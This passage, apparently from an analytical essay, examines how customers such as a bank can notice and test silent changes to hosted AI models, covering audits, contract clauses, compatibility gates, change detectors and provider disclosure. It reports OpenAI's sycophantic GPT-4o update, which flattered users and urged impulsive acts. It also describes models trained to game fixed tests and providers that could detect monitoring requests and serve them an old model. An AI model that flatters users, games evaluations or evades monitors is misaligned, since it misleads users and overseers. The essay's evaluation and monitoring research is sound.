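A vendor with many customers may prefer to send a certificate. The AI equivalent of ISO 27001 is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and routines with which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. Its controls cover subjects such as data, the effects of AI systems on people, and relations with suppliers and customers.

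An ISO 42001 certificate is evidence that the vendor has a process for assessing and changing AI systems. The certifier does not test whether the card-disputes assistant gives correct advice, and, as with ISO 27001, the certificate can remain valid after the vendor replaces the model. A customer can learn more by asking for the certificate's scope, which might cover the vendor's internal use of AI but not the product for sale. The customer can also ask for the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists the controls it applies and justifies any it leaves out.

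SOC 2 is harder to classify because its criteria can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, they already cover model behaviour. The security criteria cover how a company tests and approves changes to its software and data, and a model is software. The optional processing integrity category concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate and timely, and an assistant that gives customers the wrong deadline for a dispute is inaccurate.

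On the narrow reading, an auditor checks whether the vendor followed its procedures and kept its commitments, and has no independent standard for a good answer. "Accurate" is easy to apply to a payment total but much harder to apply to a conversation. A vendor's report can also leave out the controls of the firms it depends on, an approach auditors call the carve-out method, so a report on the assistant's vendor may not cover the controls of the developer that changed the model.

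The narrow reading describes most current reports better, but the criteria don't require it. Suppose the vendor commits, in the system description that the auditor examines, to run each customer's test conversations before switching models and to cancel the switch if fewer than 98% pass. The auditor can then pick several switches from the year and ask for the test results. The bank would still receive this evidence months later, and the auditor would not judge whether 98% was high enough. But the SOC 2 audit would cover model behaviour, because the vendor had made a specific commitment about it. Customers who want better audit reports should therefore start with the contract.

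### When the vendor doesn't know

AI-specific questions and contract terms work best when the vendor trained its own model. Many vendors rent a model from a developer on standard terms and can't answer questions about its training data, internal tests or next update. They may copy the developer's public documents into the questionnaire, in which case their answers don't independently confirm the developer's claims.

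Supporters of the second view can reply that the review is still useful when the vendor can't say when its main component will change, because the customer learns of a real weakness and can limit what the product may do. Many customers could also question the developer once, through a shared assessment of the kind that the federal proposal of September would recognise, and the developer would have more reason to respond. However, that assessment would cover only the common model. Each vendor adds its own prompts and documents, so the bank would still have to test the finished assistant.

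Small customers also lack bargaining power. A community bank can ask for 30 days' notice, but a large vendor can refuse without losing much business. Being liable for a vendor's errors doesn't get a customer better contract terms. In *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You*, Barilone (2026) argues that a mortgage servicer, which collects borrowers' payments, remains responsible for a vendor's AI errors. Barilone relies partly on the OCC's April guidance, which excludes generative AI, and on the Treasury's controls, which are voluntary, but the conclusion is probably still right under ordinary consumer law.

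Standard clauses may help more. If many customers ask for the same wording, a vendor's lawyers can review it once, and a refusal stands out more. The Treasury framework could be a common starting point. In *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), ZwillGen calls it "soft law" and expects it to become an important reference in contract negotiations, even if no regulator adopts it. But its length is a drawback for the banks with the least bargaining power. KPMG (2026), which contributed to the framework and sells help with it, has published its own guide with a five-step plan. A community bank might do better to insist on three short clauses covering a named model snapshot, notice of changes and a right to test.

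Even a truthful answer becomes outdated, and the usual response is to repeat the relevant parts of the review when the version changes rather than wait for the annual review. New York's financial regulator has endorsed a related idea for cybersecurity. According to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*, a top official there described the launch of powerful new AI models as the kind of development that can require banks and insurers to update their risk assessments. That trigger is broader than a vendor's update, because a new model can help attackers even if the bank never buys it. Launches are also easier to notice because developers advertise them.

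For a vendor's own product, a review triggered by a version change depends on notice of the change, and it takes staff time. DeepSeek's alias moved about once every two months over the period that Abraham and Bucknall studied. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each of 200 conversations, one product takes ten hours per version. A bank with forty such products, each changing six times a year, would need 2,400 hours a year, more than a full-time job. Automated grading would reduce this, and the bank could reserve the full test for products that can do serious harm.

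A bank that does all this has done much more than lengthen its questionnaire. It has a named version, a set of tests and a reason to run them again. It still has to decide how many failed tests it will accept, and it needs the power to keep the new version out of service if it fails too many.

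## The view that each model change needs its own check

In the third view, the main safeguard is a pass mark together with the power to block a new version, which people who hold the second view consider useful additions to a vendor review. Supporters of the third view think reviewing a vendor can't substitute for testing the model its customers will use. This view is common among software engineers and AI audit researchers, who treat a hosted model as a part that another company can replace at any time.

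### The argument from versions

The argument has three premises:

1. A vendor review is evidence about the version of the model that the customer examined.
2. The model can change while the vendor's controls stay the same.
3. The new version can do the customer's task worse than the old one.

A vendor can therefore pass every control while its product becomes unfit for the customer's purpose, as the furniture shop's assistant did. Supporters add that the most direct way to find out whether a new version is fit is to test it before release against a threshold set in advance.

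Defenders of existing frameworks would deny the first premise. They would say the evidence keeps up with the product because bank guidance also calls for monitoring after purchase. This is true of a bank that samples conversations every week, but that bank is already checking each new version, though only after customers have started using it.

Supporters of AI-specific contract terms would reject the second premise. If the contract specifies a model snapshot and requires the vendor to test any replacement, an untested change is a failure of the vendor's controls. This answer works as long as the vendor can keep its promise, which depends on the model's developer.

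*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides evidence for the first two premises from a fairness audit. Language models read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit on four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts each result for up to a year, so the results of an audit like this could become outdated while the city still accepted them.

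The study also shows that some findings still hold when a model is updated. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run, so a customer who found this bias in 2025 would have been right to expect it in the next model. The size and form of the bias were harder to predict. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave elite founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often. The gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, but an auditor who looked only at the sums paid to funded founders would have thought the bias was shrinking.

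The best evidence for the third premise is Xu and Wu's *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 public test questions 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Even where a newer model's overall score rose, it did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so the share would probably be lower in routine work.

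### How a compatibility gate works

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a three-part design that a customer could use to put this view into practice. A "production contract" is the customer's own list of rules for the model's behaviour, each with a measurable threshold, and not a legal agreement with the vendor. A regression suite is a set of test prompts, grouped by the kind of risk they address. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with its threshold and holds back the update for review if any group falls short.

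Their worked example is an assistant that writes code for a company's internal systems. The same structure would suit the bank's card-disputes assistant.

| Risk group | Threshold for the coding assistant | Possible threshold for the card-disputes assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Database code passes more than 95% of tests, including some mandatory ones | Gives the right filing deadline in more than 95% of conversations |
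| Format | 100% of structured outputs follow the required format | Every completed claim form is readable by the bank's software |
| Serious harm | No security violations | Never discourages a valid claim |

Separate thresholds stop an improvement in one group from hiding a failure in another. For example, a new model might explain the disputes process so much better that its average score rises, even though it discourages more people from making valid claims.

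Customers can also use the groups to decide which faults matter to them. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 percentage points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when they overlooked small formatting errors. A person reading the answers might not notice the difference, but software that expects an exact format could stop working.

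To use the gate, the customer runs every prompt several times on the current version and records the model's name and the time. It then repeats the tests on the new version. If a group fails, the customer can rewrite the prompt, change how staff use the product or switch to a fallback, and then test again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends running such tests after changes to prompts, search rankings or the document collection. The tests check for new factual errors or weaker refusals and do not require identical wording. The FDA's predetermined change control plans apply a similar idea to medical devices.

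### What trials of gates have found

Chishti and colleagues tried their design on seven of Anthropic's Claude models. They wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand through Anthropic's website. Code for databases and authentication was mostly stable, but structured output often changed from one model to another. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in data nobody had requested. A customer whose software read those answers automatically would have had a problem that an overall correctness score could miss.

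One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change to Anthropic's systems. With so few runs, the difference could also have been ordinary variation. The website did not show exact model versions, which might have revealed the cause.

The trial shows that a small team can write the rules and find real differences between models, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the formula behind the 1.5% limit on the failure rate after 200 clean conversations: 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of independent tests passed. Getting that limit below 10% takes 29 clean tests, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. Twenty-five clean tests would still allow a failure rate of about 11%. Running the same prompt five times helps show whether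 the answer is stable, but doesn't test any new situations.

A rule of "no security violations" is sensible for blocking an update after a violation, but no finite number of tests can prove that a model will never commit one. A customer should also decide what failure rate it could tolerate and run enough tests to rule out a higher one. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition.

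*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports a small test of whether automated gates catch known faults in systems that handle support tickets, using 60 examples from each of two datasets. When the researchers removed key safety instructions, the share of answers that followed policy fell by more than 90 percentage points and the gate blocked the release. It also blocked a version with a subtler fault, for which the share fell by only 2 to 8 points. The researchers had planted both faults, so the result is little evidence of how well the gate catches faults nobody expected.

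*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to commercial practice. The team works at Verint, whose question-answering product handles 5.3 million chats a month, mainly for contact-centre staff. When the product's model, Claude 3 Haiku, approached retirement, they tested eleven possible replacements. They rejected two for failing to produce the required format consistently, three because they could not be confident of an improvement in accuracy, and one because it was too slow. Verint chose two models, since neither met every need. This was a working check on a model change, but the vendor ran it and its customers had to trust the vendor's pass marks.

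### Triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation

A gate is useful only if something prompts the customer to run it. Abraham and Bucknall use existing European Union rules for general-purpose AI to propose three triggers that would place duties on the provider.

| Trigger | Change that sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Fully re-evaluate the model; its legal classification may also need another look |
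| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

For the card-disputes assistant, a component notice about a new filter could prompt the bank to run its gate the same day. The provider would not have to decide whether the filter was "material", a word that has let vendors give vague answers elsewhere. Capability and drift triggers are more demanding, because the provider has to test a change to know whether it crosses the threshold. In practice, every update would need at least a light test.

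The proposal's component list omits the model's weights, so a retrained model that stayed below the other two thresholds would apparently need no notice. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. Choosing real ones would be difficult, and they expect providers to resist because of the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar condition for certificates. Under "live certification", a certificate would name the model version and safety settings it is based on, and an auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate after a material change. This would fix the problem of certificates that stay valid through several generations of a model. Experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger recertification.

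### When the customer can't refuse

A customer of a hosted model often can't keep an update out, though the word "gate" suggests otherwise. If the vendor uses an alias, the new version may already be in service when testing starts. Even a name with a version number can be redirected to a different model, as happened on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini read the public terms of six providers and hosts and found none that guaranteed a stable model. Their stated notice periods for retiring generally available models ranged from none to six months.

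Many developers also switch models too late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to open-source applications on GitHub and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Some of those applications may not have been in active use, but others had stopped working. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on such changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, although some developers may have run tests without mentioning them.

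Supporters can reply that a customer who can't refuse a version can still refuse to use it for a particular job. The bank could send disputes to staff until the assistant passes, or keep a second model ready. Longer notice would help too. When OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, about 13% of the moves came late, compared with roughly 80% to 98% for Claude models with two to four months' notice. The comparison is imperfect because leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged earlier planning.

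This reply works for a product that the bank can suspend. If a vendor has built the model into a system the bank needs every day, the bank may find problems when it tests the new version but be unable to stop using it.

### Unforeseen failures, random variation and gaming

A test suite covers the failures its writers thought of. For example, a bank that tests only in English won't find out that a new version gives Spanish speakers the wrong deadline. Chishti and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to tell whether a suite covers enough.

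Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest testing each update on a permanent set of prompts and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions. If the bank drew the fresh set from recent conversations, the set would probably include some in Spanish. The bank could then add any prompts the model failed to the permanent set. This reduces the problem, but the bank still can't sample a kind of request that no customer has made yet.

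Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple measure of drift, the share of requests where two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering the customer or referring them to a person. If the outcome changes for 12 of 200 requests, drift is 6%. The measure would miss the card-disputes failure, because both versions answered the customer and only the advice changed. As they point out, a customer also has to score the answers.

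Random variation makes that scoring harder. To see what a customer would learn from running each test once, Xu and Wu picked one of their 50 answers to each question. Across 2,700 comparisons, 175 questions appeared to get worse, but only 87 of them were among the 202 that reliably got worse over all 50 runs. A customer relying on single runs would miss more than half of the reliable declines, and about half of the declines it saw would be false or uncertain.

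Fifty runs of the bank's 200 conversations would produce 10,000 answers, or 500 hours of reading at three minutes each. The bank may not need that many. Repeated runs show which conversations have got worse, but most thresholds concern the overall failure rate, which one run of many different conversations can estimate. Automated grading would also reduce the reading, but it makes mistakes. On Verint's own questions, the best automated grader accepted about 90% of correct answers and more than a third of wrong ones. Casey and colleagues compared it with human graders and allowed for its errors in their confidence intervals.

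A developer that knows a fixed set of tests can also train its model to pass them while other behaviour gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones, but accept that neither would solve the problem completely. A bank's private tests are safer, since the developer has never seen them. But if the bank gives its vendor all 200 conversations to run before each switch, the vendor can tune its system prompt to them, so the bank should keep some back.

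### Paying for repeated tests

Testing every change in full would be too expensive for many customers, and supporters of this view generally don't ask for it. Srivastava proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, then deciding how much testing to repeat based on the size of the change and the importance of the dependency. After a major model change, the bank would discard its evidence that the assistant gives fair advice, but it could keep its evidence that a separate payment system blocks refunds above a fixed limit, because that control works whatever the model does. Srivastava has not yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions, and the method does not account for many small changes adding up to a large one.

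*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that customers can also reuse task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the process. They still need new evidence about the model's answers after a material change. If models change too quickly for a customer to afford new tests, the proposed use may be impractical, according to the paper. This is hard on a small bank, but the expense of a new test doesn't make an old result more informative.

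Between full tests, customers can use lighter monitoring, as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends. The bank might run 20 important conversations each night and repeat all 200 if several results change. That would suit a product whose vendor gives poor notice of changes, although 20 conversations would catch only large or common failures. To choose a proportionate test for smaller failures, the bank needs to know that something has changed and roughly what.

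## Whether customers can tell that a model has changed

A customer can learn about a change to a hosted model from the provider, or detect it by repeatedly sending the model the same requests and comparing the answers. Since 2025, researchers have made this kind of testing cheap enough to run every hour. Their measurements are the best evidence of how often hosted models change.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. It showed how much behaviour can differ between versions, but did not measure how often a provider alters a model sold under the same version name. People often cite it as proof of such silent changes. Chishti and colleagues, for example, write that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% "without any version change". *Log Probability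 Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were openly different.

### Detecting a change from one word of output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness, so replies vary even when the model stays the same. The probabilities are steadier, but they shift when someone retrains the model, compresses it or edits its instructions. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities for the most likely tokens.

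Chauvin and colleagues use these log probabilities in a very small test. They send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The numbers fluctuate slightly even if nobody touches the model, because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may send it to different chips. The researchers therefore collect several replies from an earlier period and the same number from a later one, and average each token's log probability within each period. Their test statistic is the average size of the difference:

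*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens observed, and *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the averages for token *i* in the earlier and later periods. If there are only two tokens, and one's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 while the other's moves from −1.2 to −0.9, the differences are 0.2 and 0.3, and *S* is 0.25.

A permutation test shows whether 0.25 is large. The researchers mix the replies from both periods, split them at random into two new groups and calculate *S* again, many times. If the model hasn't changed, the period a reply came from makes no difference, so the real *S* should be similar to the shuffled ones. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce an *S* of 0.25 or more, the p-value is 0.003, which is strong evidence of a change.

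To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open models, some with only one extra step of training. The test scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of altered from unaltered models. An existing test that compares longer replies scored 0.670, and one based on algebra questions scored 0.878. The test had a larger advantage in cost, since an hourly check at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test of longer replies and $332 for the algebra test.

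The main limitation is that most providers don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues looked for them through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, and found them at 23% of the endpoints they could reach. An endpoint is the address where a provider serves a particular model.

### What the monitors found

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months, sending the same prompt every hour. They could not check which alarms were right, so they used a stricter rule than the permutation test. They compared 24 hours of replies with the next 24, and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

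Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A published file of weights doesn't change, but the company hosting the model decides which copy to run, at what numerical precision and with what software. The other three changes were at xAI and Microsoft's Azure service. The monitor flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Together, these three providers had about 0.27 changes per endpoint per year, while the other seven averaged about 1.1. A customer therefore has particular reason to ask about changes if its vendor rents an open-weight model from a hosting company.

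The changes are called "suspected" because no provider confirmed one. When the researchers asked about earlier cases, the hosts Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks, another host, did not reply. At least one of the 37 changes was probably trivial. At the host Chutes, the token names changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial edit to the software that splits text into tokens.

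*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the text of the replies, so it works with providers that don't return log probabilities. The test sets the model's randomness to zero, so that the model should always pick the most likely token. With most prompts, the first token is then the same every time, and a small change to the model would go unnoticed. The test therefore uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. Small fluctuations in the provider's computing make the model alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and only one of the tokens still appears.

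They settled on five such prompts, each repeated three times at every check. Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one all three times in a quarter of checks, but it will do so on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

The researchers found border inputs at 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial, they had monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One was at the host Together AI, which, according to its public changelog, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January. Customers could learn of the change from the changelog, but not from the model name in their own software.

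The eight changes in that trial equal about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. This is only weak evidence that changes are becoming more frequent, because the trial lasted barely three weeks, the selection favoured cheap endpoints, and two of the changes involved the same DeepSeek model at different hosts and may have had a common cause.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor that relies only on a model's outputs. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the spread of answers with an earlier baseline. In November 2025 it tracked the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several hosts, and the results varied widely by host. The endpoint run by Kimi K2's developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout, while nearly every check at the host DeepInfra triggered an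 alarm. Constant alarms may mean an endpoint is erratic rather than frequently updated, and the monitor can't easily distinguish the two.

### How long a review stays current

These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a reviewed version stays in service. Suppose a customer reviews a product every *T* years and the model changes at random, on average *r* times a year. The chance that the reviewed version is still running *t* years after the review is e^(−*rt*). Averaging that chance over the whole period between reviews gives the share of the time that the customer is using the version it reviewed:

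(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year (*r*) | Share of time with yearly reviews | Share of time with quarterly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 69% | 91% |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 40% | 77% |
| All ten providers | 37 | 0.86 | 67% | 90% |

A customer that reviewed its model at Fireworks once a year would spend most of the year using a version it had not reviewed. The reviewed version would have an 11% chance of lasting until the next review. With monthly reviews, the customer would be using the reviewed version 91% of the time.

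The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a constant rate, that each review is instantaneous, and that an old version never comes back. But providers sometimes update many models at once or undo an update. The rates also rest on few events. Nine changes at Fireworks are consistent with a true rate of about 1.0 to 4.2 a year, so the 40% could be anywhere from 24% to 63%. OpenAI's endpoints raised no alarms, but the researchers watched them for a combined 6.9 years, which is too short to rule out a change every two or three years.

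The formula also gives every change equal weight, although many don't affect the customer. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Parasail reported no change to the model itself. A customer that had reviewed the model a month earlier would probably have reached the same conclusions by repeating the review after the move.

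### Measuring whether a change matters

A customer can use a detector to learn that a model's outputs have shifted, but must still find out whether the product has become worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares this task to checking a laboratory scale before trusting it. Kaplan measured how often two small open models gave acceptable answers, as graded by a separate model, to questions on topics such as seeking more power than a task requires.

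Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The scores should have been the same, but they typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the questions about self-interest. Kaplan then trained the models on medical advice containing a known share of harmful answers, to see whether the scores would change. Finally, he calculated the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. That shift was about 3 to 11 points on the main sets of questions, and halving it would take four times as many questions. A better grader would have helped little, because most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers.

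The same arithmetic applies to the bank that tests its card-disputes assistant on 200 conversations. Suppose the assistant passes 95% of them before a change. If the bank treats the two rounds of testing as independent samples, it can reliably detect only a fall to about 87% or below. Repeating the same conversations makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive, but a fall from 95% to 93% would still probably look like chance. If the bank finds no decline, it should therefore also report the smallest decline it could have detected.

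Kaplan's results also show why a detected change need not be harmful. Kaplan used another team's software to read the models' internal activity as well as their answers. Training one model on correct medical advice moved its internal reading for power-seeking about twice as far as harmful content then moved it, but its answers about self-interest did not get worse. A sensitive detector would probably flag both kinds of training. However, in an unplanned comparison, training on correct advice appeared to make both models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a customer can't assume that a well-meant update is safe.

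Test settings can also hide a harmful change. One of Kaplan's models can reason step by step before it answers. After training in which 75% of the medical answers were harmful, it looked almost the same with reasoning on as a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest was 30 points lower. A vendor might reduce or disable reasoning later to save money, so the bank should test with the setting its customers will get and test again if the vendor changes it. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary commercial updates cause such damage.

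The bank could use a cheap detector to decide when to repeat its 200 conversations. At ten hours per full test and 0.86 changes a year, it would spend about nine hours a year on these tests, compared with 120 if it ran them every month. The time saved depends on monitoring the right endpoint. If the bank opened its own account and monitored the developer's model directly, it would miss any change the vendor made to the system prompt or filters. Monitoring the finished assistant avoids this problem, although border inputs may be harder to find when every request includes a long system prompt.

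### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

Developers can miss harmful changes even though they have far more data than any customer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that anyone who had tested GPT-4o just before the update had no way to tell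 whether the results were still valid.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI believes that several changes that each looked promising worked badly together. One was a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people.

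The furniture shop's assistant had the same kind of fault, since it promised late refunds to customers who complained at length. A test suite could have caught it only if someone had thought to include persistent customers. A promise to give notice of "material" changes would not have helped much either, because the vendor has to decide what is material before it knows what the change will do. OpenAI made that decision wrongly despite having the test results, and did not announce the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce subtle updates to ChatGPT's models as well.

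### Anthropic's quality faults

Anthropic's models got worse in August 2025, although Anthropic hadn't deliberately changed them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run Claude. On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. A second bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A third, introduced at about the same time, could exclude the most likely next token from the model's options.

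The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users had a much worse experience than others, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there.

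A customer would have struggled to detect the first bug. If a customer had tested 200 conversations with one request each in early August, only one or two would have gone to the wrong servers on average. Even if those answers had been poor, the customer could reasonably have attributed them to ordinary variation. At the peak, about 32 of the 200 would have gone to the wrong servers, and a repeated test might have shown a difference.

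Anthropic also had difficulty detecting the decline that users were reporting. Its evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred. Anthropic has said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load and that bugs alone caused the decline, but the cause makes little immediate difference to a customer receiving worse answers.

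Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place. Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. A notification clause would have done little to shorten that delay, because a provider can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about. A clause requiring the provider to investigate customers' reports and publish its findings would have been more useful.

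The effects also depended on where customers bought the model. The routing error reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs affected neither service. If a vendor told a bank that it used Claude Sonnet 4 but did not name the host, the bank could not have told from that how exposed the product was.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that caused problems in the software around the model, affecting its coding assistant and related products. In March, Anthropic reduced the assistant's default reasoning effort and told users about it in the product. A later bug repeatedly erased the assistant's earlier reasoning during some sessions. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short reduced coding quality. Anthropic had corrected all three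 by 20 April. Its API was not affected, so a customer monitoring it would have found nothing wrong.

### What providers disclose

If outside testing is difficult, customers might hope to rely on providers' documents. Abraham and Bucknall measured how well outsiders can use those documents to track changes after release. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that offer their own models through an API, and added four questions for seven hosting services.

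The nine companies averaged 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta scored lowest, with 8. A single rater scored the companies, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Another rater might have scored some answers differently. A low score means the researchers could not find public information, and does not show that a company lacks good internal controls.

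| Public information or permission | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the model in service is the one evaluated | 0 |

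The companies publish a good deal about safety, but customers often can't match this information to the model in a product. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which of the dated snapshots in OpenAI's API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit because some of its figures combine results from several internal versions.

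Even with an exact model name, customers would have to trust the provider, because no public information proves that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a reply match those that were evaluated. This matters most to a customer that relies on the developer's safety results instead of running its own tests. A customer that tests its own product has direct evidence, although it still can't be certain that the system will stay the same.

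Independent monitors could help customers detect model changes, but six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking to some degree. Cohere does so explicitly, even though it earned the highest percentage on the scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think those clauses could extend to benchmarking. A bank checking its own assistant is not building a rival model, so the clauses probably pose little risk to it. They pose more risk to research groups and companies that sell monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, audits or regulation.

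Providers can also make monitoring harder without forbidding it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which made the one-token test more expensive there. Chauvin and colleagues could still run the original test through OpenAI's own API, and they give no evidence that OpenAI meant to obstruct them. They also note that a provider could in principle recognise monitoring requests and use the old model only for those. A provider caught doing this would risk serious damage to its reputation.

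### Version pinning and content hashes

A customer can avoid some changes through version pinning, where the vendor's software requests a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. Pinning would have kept the card-disputes assistant on its original model until the vendor chose to switch, giving the bank time to test the replacement.

A reviewer can't always recognise a fixed snapshot from its name. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for snapshots that it says will not change. A questionnaire that accepts only dated names would wrongly reject these snapshots. Reviewers would do better to ask for the provider's documentation showing that the name refers to one fixed version.

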